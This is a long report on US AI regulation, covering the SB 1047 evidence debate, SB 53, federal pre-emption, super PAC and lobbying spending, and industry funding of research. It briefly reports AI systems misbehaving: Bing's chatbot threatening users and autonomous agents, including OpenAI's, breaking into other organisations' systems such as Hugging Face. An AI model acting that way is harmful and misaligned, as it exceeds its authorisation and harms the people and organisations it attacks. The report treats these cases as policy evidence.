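Measuring the difference is much harder than defining it. Suppose that one in 10,000 people who try to make a biological weapon would succeed with existing tools, and that AI would raise this to one in 5,000. If 1,000 people tried each year, AI would add an average of one success every ten years, which could be a catastrophe. By the formula used earlier for relative risk, a trial would need about 235,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and all of them would have to be trying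 to make a weapon. Researchers can only study substitutes, such as whether volunteers with AI complete harmless laboratory tasks more often. Casado did not say which substitutes would be enough, just as the cigarette companies never said what would count as proof.

How much risk a new model seems to add also depends on the baseline it is compared with. If each model raises an attacker's chance of success by 10% over the previous one, no single release looks alarming, but ten releases multiply the chance by about 2.6. The court that upheld limits on leaded petrol had rejected a similar attempt to judge each part of a danger separately. SB 1047 avoided most of this problem because a developer could not excuse a new model by arguing that an earlier covered model would reveal the same information.

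"Evidence-based AI policy" is a broader position, and many of its supporters had no commercial stake in it. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, argued that scientific understanding should inform policy, and that the risks behind any "highly committal" policy should meet "a high evidentiary standard". It proposed that researchers list the risks, study the marginal risk of each, list possible policies, and then work out which would suit which circumstances. Alondra Nelson, one of the co-authors, had led the White House's work on a blueprint for an AI bill of rights, so it is hard to dismiss the whole group as opponents of regulation.

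Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both at Princeton, argue in their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that estimating the probability of disaster from artificial general intelligence is "not meaningful", because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". This objection is stronger than most of those the oil industry made, because AI forecasters have nothing like the physics behind Exxon's projections. Still, a probability that nobody can estimate is not necessarily low. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should avoid committing themselves while the uncertainty lasts, which leaves open how much a government can do without committing itself.

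### The case for rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues, three computer scientists who favour regulation, accept that evidence is indispensable but object to waiting for it, because the evidence that emerges without regulation is biased. Developers choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Researchers also study what is easy to measure. They can readily detect slurs in a model's output, but subtler prejudices persist after developers have trained the slurs away. Many of the researchers also work for, or have taken money from, the companies a law would affect.

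A record without accidents can mislead too. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it broke up on its tenth in 1986, and according to Casper and colleagues, the earlier successes were one reason engineers neglected warnings. Nine successes are statistically consistent with a failure rate as high as 28%. A lack of accidents is therefore weak evidence of safety when there have been few chances for one to occur, and in 2024 only a handful of models were near SB 1047's threshold.

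Their sharpest criticism of Bommasani's article is that it did not mention the company affiliations of five of its seventeen authors. One was Meta's vice-president for AI research, and the others had co-founded AI or data companies such as World Labs, Together AI and Databricks. In October 2024 the article gained a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but the note did not name them. The authors should have disclosed these affiliations, because a legislator who knew about them might have read the article differently.

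The comparison with tobacco is limited. Cigarette companies secretly paid for reviews of second-hand smoke, but Casper and colleagues offer no evidence that any company paid for this article or shaped its text, and they identify no such ties for the other twelve authors. Some of the five held posts that were well known among AI researchers, which makes deliberate concealment less likely.

Casper and colleagues propose that governments separate two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may build or sell, as a ban on a food ingredient does. Process regulation governs how developers test, document and report, as nutrition labelling rules do for food. They accept that scientific uncertainty can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they think "the exact opposite applies" to process rules, because these supply the missing evidence. Their fifteen suggestions include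 registering large models, commissioning outside risk assessments, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

The threshold from the ephedra case, p > B ÷ (B + H), shows why the distinction matters. If the harm is the bill's figure of $500 million, and banning the release of a harmless model would cost society $5 billion in lost benefits, the ban is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is above about 91%. A reporting rule that cost $10 million and prevented only a tenth of the harm would be worthwhile above a probability of about 17%. If the possible harm were $50 billion, the two thresholds would fall to about 9% and 0.2%. These costs are invented, but they show that someone who cannot estimate the probability at all can reasonably oppose the ban and support the reporting rule.

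Process rules also have weaknesses. Some critics object that the paperwork is burdensome, and Casper and colleagues reply that large developers have already promised to do much of it. Others object that it will lead to stricter laws later, and they reply that voters are entitled to act on what they learn. Andreessen Horowitz raised a better objection in its letter, where it argued that lawyers would tell companies to list every conceivable risk and the useful warnings would be lost among the rest. The firm cited research on financial disclosures which found that, beyond a certain point, analysts made worse decisions as companies disclosed more.

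But companies may write down very little unless the law requires it. Casper and colleagues quote a legal guide that warns firms that opposing lawyers may use employees' emails about safety concerns at trial. DuPont's files on C8 were valuable to the public because its doctors had recorded what they found. A rule that prescribes the tests and requires the raw results would do more to prevent both problems than one that requires a general list of dangers.

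SB 1047 mostly regulated process, and its one substantive clause was the ban on release. The complaint about missing evidence was strongest against that ban. It was weak against the rest of the bill, as Lofgren and Eshoo conceded when they welcomed the reporting rules.

### Do similar words show similar motives?

Casper and colleagues also ask readers to guess the origin of three quotations with the subject blanked out. In the first, a cancer doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965 wants no action unless "reasonably positive evidence" supports it. In the second, from a 2024 letter about SB 1047, Lofgren and other members of Congress criticise a "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks" and say "current evidence suggests otherwise". In the third, from a 1990 paper opposing action on climate change, Fred Singer calls the scientific base "too uncertain to justify drastic action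 at this time".

The resemblance is real, but the comparison leaves out people who doubted the evidence in good faith. GAO's auditors said much the same about the FDA's ephedra data in 1999, and they were largely right. People who call evidence too weak use similar words whether or not they are sincere. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called a demand for scientific proof "usually the first reaction of the guilty", but careful people often react that way too.

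The quotation also lacks context. Lofgren's own letter of 7 August contains a nearly identical sentence about what "current evidence" suggests, where it refers only to openly released models. She was citing a federal report that had studied these models and advised the government to monitor but not yet restrict them. She was relying on a recent official review of a specific question, while the doctor in 1965 was disputing a danger that the Surgeon General had confirmed the year before. Casper and colleagues also quote Newsom's demand for "empirical evidence and science" but leave out his refusal to wait for a catastrophe. They do warn readers against drawing conclusions from quotations out of context.

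In the historical cases, the most damaging evidence was internal documents showing that companies said one thing in private and another in public. No comparable documents have emerged about SB 1047. In public, the leading developers often described AI's risks in more alarming terms than their trade associations did, the reverse of the pattern at Exxon.

### From the veto to SB 53

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he announced that Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, and other experts would help the state develop guardrails for AI. They would work on an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of the most advanced models, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Li was one of the five authors whose company ties had gone unlisted, and Bommasani became a lead writer of the resulting document. Anyone who suspected them of wanting delay had reason to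 expect the document to call for more research.

The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, rejected the idea that only past harm counts as evidence, observing that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict what one would do. It said the evidence that models could assist weapon-makers or escape human control had grown stronger, even since its March draft. It also used the histories of tobacco and fossil fuels to argue that the public suffers when companies alone hold the evidence about their products. It recommended public disclosure, outside assessment, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

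Wiener turned much of this into a second bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It kept most of the process regulation and dropped the ban on release:

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with yearly revenue over $500 million |
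| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |
| Compulsory outside audit | Every year | No |
| Compulsory shutdown capability | Yes | No |
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Largest fine | 10% of training cost, 30% for repeats | $1 million per violation |

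The new law also kept an exclusion for information available elsewhere, so marginal risk remained part of the test. Anthropic, a leading developer, supported the bill, while several industry groups still opposed it. The veto delayed California's reporting rules by about a year, from January 2025, when SB 1047 would have taken effect, to January 2026, when SB 53 did. That is short compared with the nine and a half years between the two benzene rules. Losing the audits and the limit on release matters more than the delay, if those measures would have worked.

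New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with its own ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to replace much of the text with language close to SB 53's. By then much of the debate had moved from whether the risks were real to whether states should regulate AI at all.

The argument that evidence is missing was also used against risks that SB 1047's critics had called proven. Lofgren had cited discrimination as a demonstrable harm that deserved attention before hypothetical ones. Jacob Helberg, a technology adviser whom Casper and colleagues quote on the priorities of the second Trump administration, called action on AI discrimination "a solution in search of a problem" and said there had not been "massive evidence" of it. A legislator who gives up a bill on speculative risks to focus on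 proven ones may find that other opponents consider those speculative too.

### Which risks were still hypothetical by late 2026

In 2026 leading developers disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had broken into other organisations' computer systems. These incidents undercut the Chamber of Progress's 2024 claim that SB 1047 had more in common with *Blade Runner* or *The Terminator* than with the real world. The bill's definition of a safety incident included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. At least some of the intrusions would probably have met that definition.

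None of them is known to have caused a critical harm as the bill defined it. No one had documented an AI model enabling a mass-casualty attack either, so NetChoice's statement about mass casualties was still accurate. The intrusions do not show that such an attack is likely, because breaking into a computer and making a pathogen require different skills and materials. But the statement would have stayed accurate until the first such attack, however much the danger grew in the meantime, so it is a poor guide to when a government should act.

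It is also unclear how much SB 1047 would have helped. Several of the intrusions took place while developers were testing the agents, and the bill's ban on release did not apply to models used only for training or reasonable evaluation. The ban, which was the clause opponents had the best reason to call premature, would therefore not have applied in those cases. The duties that did cover models under test were the security measures, the safety plan, the shutdown capability and the 72-hour report.

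## AI lobbying in 2025 and 2026: pre-emption, campaign money and public warnings

States began to regulate AI before Congress did, and companies that disliked the new laws sought federal pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Cigarette companies had benefited from pre-emption in 1965, when the Act that put a mild warning on cigarette packets also stopped states from requiring a stronger one. A company that wins pre-emption does not have to persuade fifty legislatures that its product is safe, or even that the evidence is unclear.

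### From a ten-year ban on state laws to a three-year one

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years by adding a moratorium to President Trump's main budget bill. The moratorium included no federal rules to replace the state ones. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July, and a later attempt to pass a moratorium through the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

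President Trump could not repeal state AI laws alone, so he tried financial pressure. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that his executive order of December 2025 told the Commerce Department to withhold part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override burdensome state laws. AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) reports that White House AI adviser David Sacks said "50 different state regulatory regimes" threatened innovation and America's lead over other countries.

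In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft bill that would, for three years, bar states from regulating how developers build AI models. States could still regulate how people use them. As a concession to supporters of state regulation, the bill would require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and submit to an independent audit every six months. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. These duties were stricter than those in California's SB 53, which requires no outside audit, but they would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Unions and consumer groups rejected the draft. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced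 AI".

A company that only wanted a single set of rules could have accepted the 2026 draft, but one that wanted no rules would have preferred the 2025 moratorium. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Trahan was then rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill she had co-authored with Obernolte, to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. This would let California keep or pass stricter rules. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December.

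The main argument for pre-emption is that differing state laws form a "patchwork". It has some merit, because a developer sells the same model everywhere, and conflicting rules add costs without necessarily adding safety. If each additional law cost a company $200,000 a year to follow, twenty would cost $4 million a year, which could ruin a start-up with $5 million in revenue but would barely affect a company with $5 billion. The argument is weaker against laws on the most powerful models, because California's SB 53 places its main duties on large companies and New York's law is similar. It is stronger against the many state laws on hiring, privacy, deepfakes and workplace surveillance, which differ more.

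Some of the organisations making this argument also took part in the dispute over second-hand smoke. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) describes a May 2026 event, hosted by the Washington Legal Foundation, where a Cato Institute fellow warned that a patchwork could disrupt innovation. In the smoking dispute, Cato published the article "Smoke and Mirrors", and the Foundation backed the tobacco companies against the EPA. But both groups oppose many kinds of regulation, so their involvement is weak evidence that AI companies copied a tobacco strategy.

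### What Leading the Future bought

In August 2025, AI industry supporters launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), a newsletter that draws on reporting by The Intercept and NOTUS, traces the model to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that punished opponents and rewarded allies in both parties. Leading the Future had one affiliate for Democrats, Think Big, and another for Republicans, American Mission. Its non-profit arm, Build American AI, could run advertisements without naming its donors.

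The network said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Its main committee reported to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) that it had raised $50.3 million directly. The affiliates and the non-profit may account for the rest, but the $125 million figure is self-reported. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave about $25 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $12.5 million in 2025.

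Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. According to *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025), the group called his bill an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would help China win the race for AI leadership. In that statement, the group objected to the law's effects without denying that AI is dangerous. FEC records reviewed for Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* show that Think Big spent over $8 million against him. Bores lost his primary in June.

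Money alone may not explain his defeat. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First, a rival group that favours stricter oversight, spent $15 million on his behalf, almost twice as much. He might have lost even without any AI money.

Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates in the November elections, and 41 had won when NDTV Profit published its count, with two races undecided. Public First backed 17, of whom 10 won. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats, so its higher win rate may not reflect its spending. For example, a group that backed 40 candidates who each had a 97% chance of winning and eight who each had a 50% chance would expect about 43 wins even if its money had no effect.

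Most of Leading the Future's candidates in competitive races lost, according to WIRED reporting cited in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Its most expensive loss was Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. Reports of the spending on her range from just over $2 million to $4.8 million, partly because some count only American Mission, while others, such as UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, add Building the Future, a new committee linked to it. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law.

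A super PAC can influence legislators without winning elections. If a politician sees a colleague face $8 million of hostile advertising after writing an AI law, she may decide not to write one. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, believes the advertising was meant to deter legislators in this way. The effect would be hard to observe, because nobody records the bills that legislators decide not to introduce. But intimidation would probably have worked better if the group had looked more popular. In an exit poll cited by NDTV Profit, two-thirds of voters said they thought AI would do society more harm than good.

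### Lobbying money, and what it leaves out

Lobbying is much cheaper than elections. In the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia, which makes the leading AI chips, reported spending $2.15 million on federal lobbying, while Anthropic reported $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) notes that these figures add up to $5.79 million, but that the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, announced a total of $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting methods. Those methods make the companies harder to compare but do not by themselves explain a $1.7 million difference, so the sum of the filings is the safer figure.

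Other figures also conflict. Infobae reports that Nvidia spent $6.04 million in the first nine months of 2026 and that its spending rose 53.5% between the second and third quarters. Together with the third-quarter filing, those figures imply it spent about $2.5 million in the first quarter. But UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*, citing The Verge, says the company had never spent more than $2 million in a quarter before the third quarter.

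The Financial Times found that Anthropic spent $3.53 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026 and OpenAI spent $2.22 million. It also found that OpenAI's spending had nearly doubled from a year earlier, which implies roughly $1.2 million in the first half of 2025. PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* had put OpenAI's spending for that period at $1.8 million, so at least one report is wrong.

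| Amount | What it covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| $5.79 million | Lobbying by Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI, July to September 2026 | The companies' filings |
| $7.5 million | The same lobbying | POGO's analysis |
| $50.3 million | Money raised directly by Leading the Future's main committee | FEC filing |
| $125 million | Money raised by its whole network in the second half of 2025 | The group's own account |
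| At least $54 million | Leading the Future's spending on the midterms | Press count |
| Over $63 million | Public First's spending on the midterms | The group's own account |

AI companies' lobbying spending has clearly grown, even if some totals are unclear. Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Three years later, its spending was about 40 times as high. But AI firms were mostly catching up with older technology companies. Meta alone spent $5.1 million in the third quarter of 2023, nearly as much as the three AI companies together in 2026.

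Lobbying filings usually list only the subjects a company discussed. Anthropic reported contacts about child safety, export controls and who should pay for data centres' electricity, while OpenAI reported discussing cybersecurity tests, safety oversight and copyright. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that such entries do not show whether a company supported or opposed a measure, or whether it succeeded. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety group, told Infobae that all the money was on the side of no regulation, but Public First's spending contradicts that claim.

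A lobbying total cannot measure how hard companies tried to delay rules, because some of the lobbying asked for government help. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, says in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) that the campaign sought support for the industry as much as it tried to deter regulation.

### Harm or cost?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains enough influence over its regulators that they serve it rather than the public. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture. These tactics and arguments fall into five groups and range from lobbying and political donations to breaking existing laws. The researchers then searched 100 news articles on AI policy and found 249 instances.

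The researchers drew 25 of the articles at random from 100 that they had shared in a private forum and chosen because they concerned regulation and capture. For the other 75, they searched Google News for coverage around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. The search covered periods between October 2023 and March 2025 and returned 24,629 results. The researchers kept only Reuters articles and filtered the headlines by keyword, which left 683 articles. Of these, 181 appeared relevant, and the researchers sampled 75 from those.

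The results depended heavily on the choice of articles, with lobbying appearing in 40% of the forum articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones. The labels were also hard to apply. Two researchers read each article separately and at first chose identical mechanisms for only 21 of the 100, at least one in common for another 44, and none in common for 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped labels they could not agree on. This removed some mistakes, but another pair of readers might have settled on a different list.

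The study also recorded "narratives", the arguments used to justify capture, and found at least one in 49 articles:

| Narrative | Articles out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Regulation stifles innovation | 16 |
| Red tape | 15 |
| National interest, such as the "AI race" | Between 12 and 15 |
| Competitiveness | 12 |
| Inconsistent rules | 7 |

The six less common narratives included claims that lawmakers misunderstand technology and that regulation should wait until the technology matures. The claim that AI's harms are unproven was not among the eleven narratives.

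That absence is partly due to how the researchers sorted their findings. They classed playing down danger as one mechanism, "undermining risks/harms", and unscientific reports as another, "speculative studies". Both belong to a group of tactics for influencing knowledge and public debate, which appeared in 55 articles. But the group also includes advertising, hype, event sponsorship and governments repeating industry arguments, so that count does not show how common doubt about harm was. The paper's summary of its results emphasises the three leading narratives and the evasion of existing laws, rather than the two mechanisms closest to manufactured doubt.

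The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* says that AI companies use techniques similar to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. The study it describes is weak evidence for this, because Birhane and colleagues based their list of mechanisms partly on research into those industries, which made them likely to find similarities. They also count it as evidence of capture when a government adopts industry's arguments, even if its officials sincerely believe the rules cost too much. They say that they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it.

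Despite these weaknesses, the study's findings are consistent with the later fight over pre-emption. Sacks, Leading the Future and the Cato fellow all warned about what rules would cost. Some opponents of SB 1047 had called AI's dangers theoretical, but in 2025 and 2026 the main public argument was about cost. The campaign therefore resembled the oil industry's warnings about the cost of cutting emissions more than the tobacco industry's claim of "no proof".

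### Companies that warn about their own products

Several leading AI developers have publicly described their products as potentially catastrophic, whereas cigarette companies denied in public what their own scientists told them in private. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority. The industry issued further warnings in 2026, including a July letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety rules. OpenAI also acknowledged that its agents had broken into the software platform Hugging Face in July, and described this as the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. Hugging Face could have revealed the attack anyway, but OpenAI did not try to minimise it in this description.

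The simplest explanation is that the people giving these warnings believe them. Warnings can frighten customers and invite regulation, and some AI executives expressed similar fears before they had much to sell. In 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic, Dario Amodei co-wrote a paper on accidents in AI systems. But the companies kept building the systems they described as dangerous. Their usual defence is that less careful developers would build them otherwise. Executives can sincerely believe this, but they also have a financial interest in believing it, because their income depends on continuing the work.

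AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies automated decisions, claims that talk of future risk displaces action on present harm. A legislator who spends a year on human extinction has less time for software that rejects job applicants unfairly. The tobacco industry also redirected attention when it paid for research into other causes of cancer. The AI case would differ because companies would be drawing attention away from a smaller harm by warning that their own products could cause a much larger one.

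The June 2026 draft partly supports AlgorithmWatch's view. Its safety plans focused on risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so a system that discriminated against thousands of applicants would not meet that definition. But the draft preserved state civil rights laws and let states keep regulating how people use AI. States were also acting on present harms. A Texas law that took effect in 2026, for example, bars developers from making AI that encourages suicide. If warnings about the future had displaced this work, there would probably be fewer such laws, although nobody can know how many laws states would have passed without the warnings.

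Other critics suspect that large companies ask for rules that suit them. There is a precedent in tobacco, where Philip Morris supported the 2009 law that gave the FDA authority over cigarettes. Its competitors called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because limits on advertising would make it harder for them to win customers from Philip Morris, the market leader.

OpenAI lobbied for antitrust protection when competitors share safety information. This could help firms warn each other about attacks, but it might also make it easier for them to cooperate against rivals. AI companies could also benefit if a mandatory national rule replaced stricter state ones. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) argues that companies use technical methods, including AI evaluations and privacy tools, to shape the content and effects of regulations. It compares this with file-sharing networks, whose designers wrote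 their software to try to weaken the effect of copyright law.

SB 53 and the June draft place their main duties on developers earning more than $500 million. That weakens the common charge that safety rules protect incumbents by imposing fixed costs that are harder for small rivals to bear.

All three explanations can be true of the same company. An executive may fear the technology, prefer to discuss distant dangers and support only the rules his company can easily meet. What the companies and their leaders pay for is better evidence than what they say:

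| Company | Election spending | What the money supported |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action | Stricter oversight of AI |
| OpenAI | Its president and his wife gave about $25 million to Leading the Future | A light national framework in place of state laws |
| Meta | Pledged "tens of millions" to one of its two super PACs | Candidates friendly to AI |
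| Andreessen Horowitz | Its founders gave $25 million to Leading the Future in 2025 | A light national framework in place of state laws |

Anthropic's donations make its warnings more credible, because it paid to elect people who might restrict its own products. The donations do not prove that its motives were unselfish, since it could also gain if the rules hurt its competitors more. OpenAI's position is harder to interpret. Brockman's donations were personal, and in September he backed out of giving another $25 million, according to Daily Caller News Foundation, which cites The New York Times. OpenAI called for mandatory rules the same month, but no evidence connects the two decisions. Calling for national rules without specifying how strict they should be is also compatible with Leading the Future's aims.

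The tobacco comparison applies differently to Andreessen Horowitz. The firm has consistently argued against the rules, without first warning of catastrophe. No public evidence shows that it privately believed in dangers it denied in public.

### A promise in place of a law

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta agreed at the White House to regulate themselves. According to Infobae, they promised internal controls, board supervision and outside audits. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it was voluntary, so breaking it would not be illegal.

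The tobacco industry made similar promises. American cigarette makers adopted an advertising code in April 1964, three months after the Surgeon General's report, while the Federal Trade Commission was preparing to require health warnings. The code restricted health claims and advertising to young people, and an administrator could fine a company up to $100,000, roughly $1 million in today's money. The 1965 Act requiring warnings on packets temporarily barred the Commission from requiring them in advertisements. The companies could cite the code to argue that stronger rules were unnecessary, though their influence in Congress might have produced the same result without it.

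Britain relied on voluntary agreements for longer. From 1971 the government negotiated with cigarette makers over packet warnings and advertising, and Parliament did not ban most tobacco advertising until 2002. The agreements put warnings on packets without waiting for legislation, but the industry had to consent to each change, so it could refuse the measures most likely to reduce sales.

The White House accord is broader than the 1964 code because it covers how companies manage their systems, not only how they advertise them. Its enforcement is weaker because it has no equivalent of the code's $100,000 fine. Some of the companies that signed the accord had already issued public warnings, whereas in 1964 the cigarette makers still disputed that their product caused disease.

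How much the accord delays regulation depends on whether it replaces binding rules. SB 53 was still in force when the companies signed, so their promises added to existing duties in California. If Congress overrode such laws and left only the accord, the companies would have replaced legal duties with voluntary promises without having to dispute any study of AI's dangers.

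## Company money in AI research

Several of the companies that signed the White House accord also fund academic research. This funding could delay regulation as tobacco money did only if it changed researchers' conclusions and the changed conclusions then delayed a rule. The payments are easy to document, and there is some evidence that companies influence which questions researchers study and how they word the answers. But no study appears to have measured whether funding changes conclusions about AI's harms, and nobody has traced a delayed AI rule to a funded paper.

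### Counting the ties

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) made an early count of computer science professors' ties to technology companies. The name alludes to Project Whitecoat, in which Philip Morris secretly looked for European scientists who might testify against limits on second-hand smoke. Abdalla and Abdalla listed 267 professors at the University of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, and searched their websites and CVs for links to 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Of the professors whose funding they could establish, 52% had received a grant or award directly from one of the companies. The figure rose to 84% when they also counted company jobs, internships and graduate fellowships. Of the 33 professors who had written about AI ethics and whose history was known, 32 had at least one of these ties.

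These percentages leave out professors whose websites gave too little information. For direct grants, this excluded 118 of the 267. The share with a direct grant would be 29% if none of the 118 had one and 73% if all of them did. For ties of any kind, the range is 47% to 91%. Casper and colleagues cite the study as showing that "the large majority" of academic computer scientists have taken money from large technology companies or worked for them. The data cannot establish that even for these four universities, and Abdalla and Abdalla warn against generalising from elite institutions.

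More recent studies have counted papers instead of people. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) used the acknowledgements in nearly 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, the last year of data. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) looked at authors' employers in research on how computers process language. *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) examined 104,226 papers that cite an AI model, from across the sciences. Most of the funders it classes as "private" are companies, but the category also includes charitable foundations.

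| What the researchers counted | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Professors at four universities with a direct company grant or award | Whole career | 52% of those with known funding |
| The same professors, with any financial tie | Whole career | 84% of those with known funding |
| Papers at ten AI conferences acknowledging company funding | 2022 | 9% |
| Language-processing papers with a company author | 2024 | Over 33% |
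| Scientific papers citing an AI model and acknowledging private funding | 2018–2025 | About 15% |

The high and low figures are compatible because the career figures show how many researchers have dealt with the companies at some point, while the acknowledgements show how much current work the companies openly pay for. A professor with a one in ten chance of winning a company grant each year would have a 79% chance of winning at least one in 15 years, even though only a tenth of her colleagues would win one in any given year.

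### What a test of the funding effect would need

Barnes and Bero could measure a funding effect in the dispute over second-hand smoke because they had 106 reviews of the same question. Nobody appears to have sorted papers on AI's harms by funder and compared their conclusions.

The closest study, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), compares the topics of 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five leading AI companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and their attention to bias declined. Only 4% of their papers dealt with risks that arise in use, such as persuasion, medical advice or false information. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, but the figure for the universities was just 6%, so academics neglected these subjects nearly as much.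 Companies also have an innocent reason to do more of the early testing, since they have the models before anyone else does.

In food research, *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* compared the conclusions of reviews on whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. Of the 22 reviews by authors with food-industry ties, 18 reached favourable conclusions, compared with four of the nine by other authors. Competitors of the sweetener industry had paid for the other four reviews by authors with ties, all of them unfavourable, so the conclusions tended to follow the funder's interests in either direction.

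This pattern does not always appear. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes*, a review of 67 trials of probiotics and similar ingredients in infant formula, found no significant link between funding and conclusions. Conclusions were positive in 80% of the company-sponsored trials and 64% of those with other sponsors, but only 11 trials had other sponsors. A comparison that small would detect a real gap of 16 percentage points less than one time in five, so the review can't confirm or rule out a funding effect.

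A study of AI would need to be much larger. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like the one Cochrane found for drugs (60% against 76%), researchers would need about 130 papers on AI's harms in each group, and they would have to know which group each paper belonged to.

That second requirement may be harder to meet. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) searched public records for ties between technology companies and the researchers behind 295 papers in leading journals. It found ties recent enough to call for disclosure in 49% of the papers, but only 20% disclosed any. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had such a tie. If AI papers were similar, many papers in the group that looked independent would have company-linked authors. The apparent gap would shrink from 16 points to about nine,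 and researchers would need about 370 papers in each group, nearly three times as many.

### Five methods, mostly from social media

Without such a comparison, the best evidence that companies shape research comes from individual cases. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) collects many of them. It treats AI as part of the same problem, but nearly all its examples are about social media.

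One method is selective publication. Facebook employees published a paper reporting that hate speech fell substantially after the company banned several key accounts. Hate speech was also falling from a peak across all platforms at the time, so the ban may not have caused the decline. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no paper in which Facebook reported a failed intervention, and they suspect the company tried others first. Their suspicion is reasonable, but it rests on the absence of papers. Leaked files from Meta, Facebook's owner, provide firmer evidence that a company withheld unwelcome findings.

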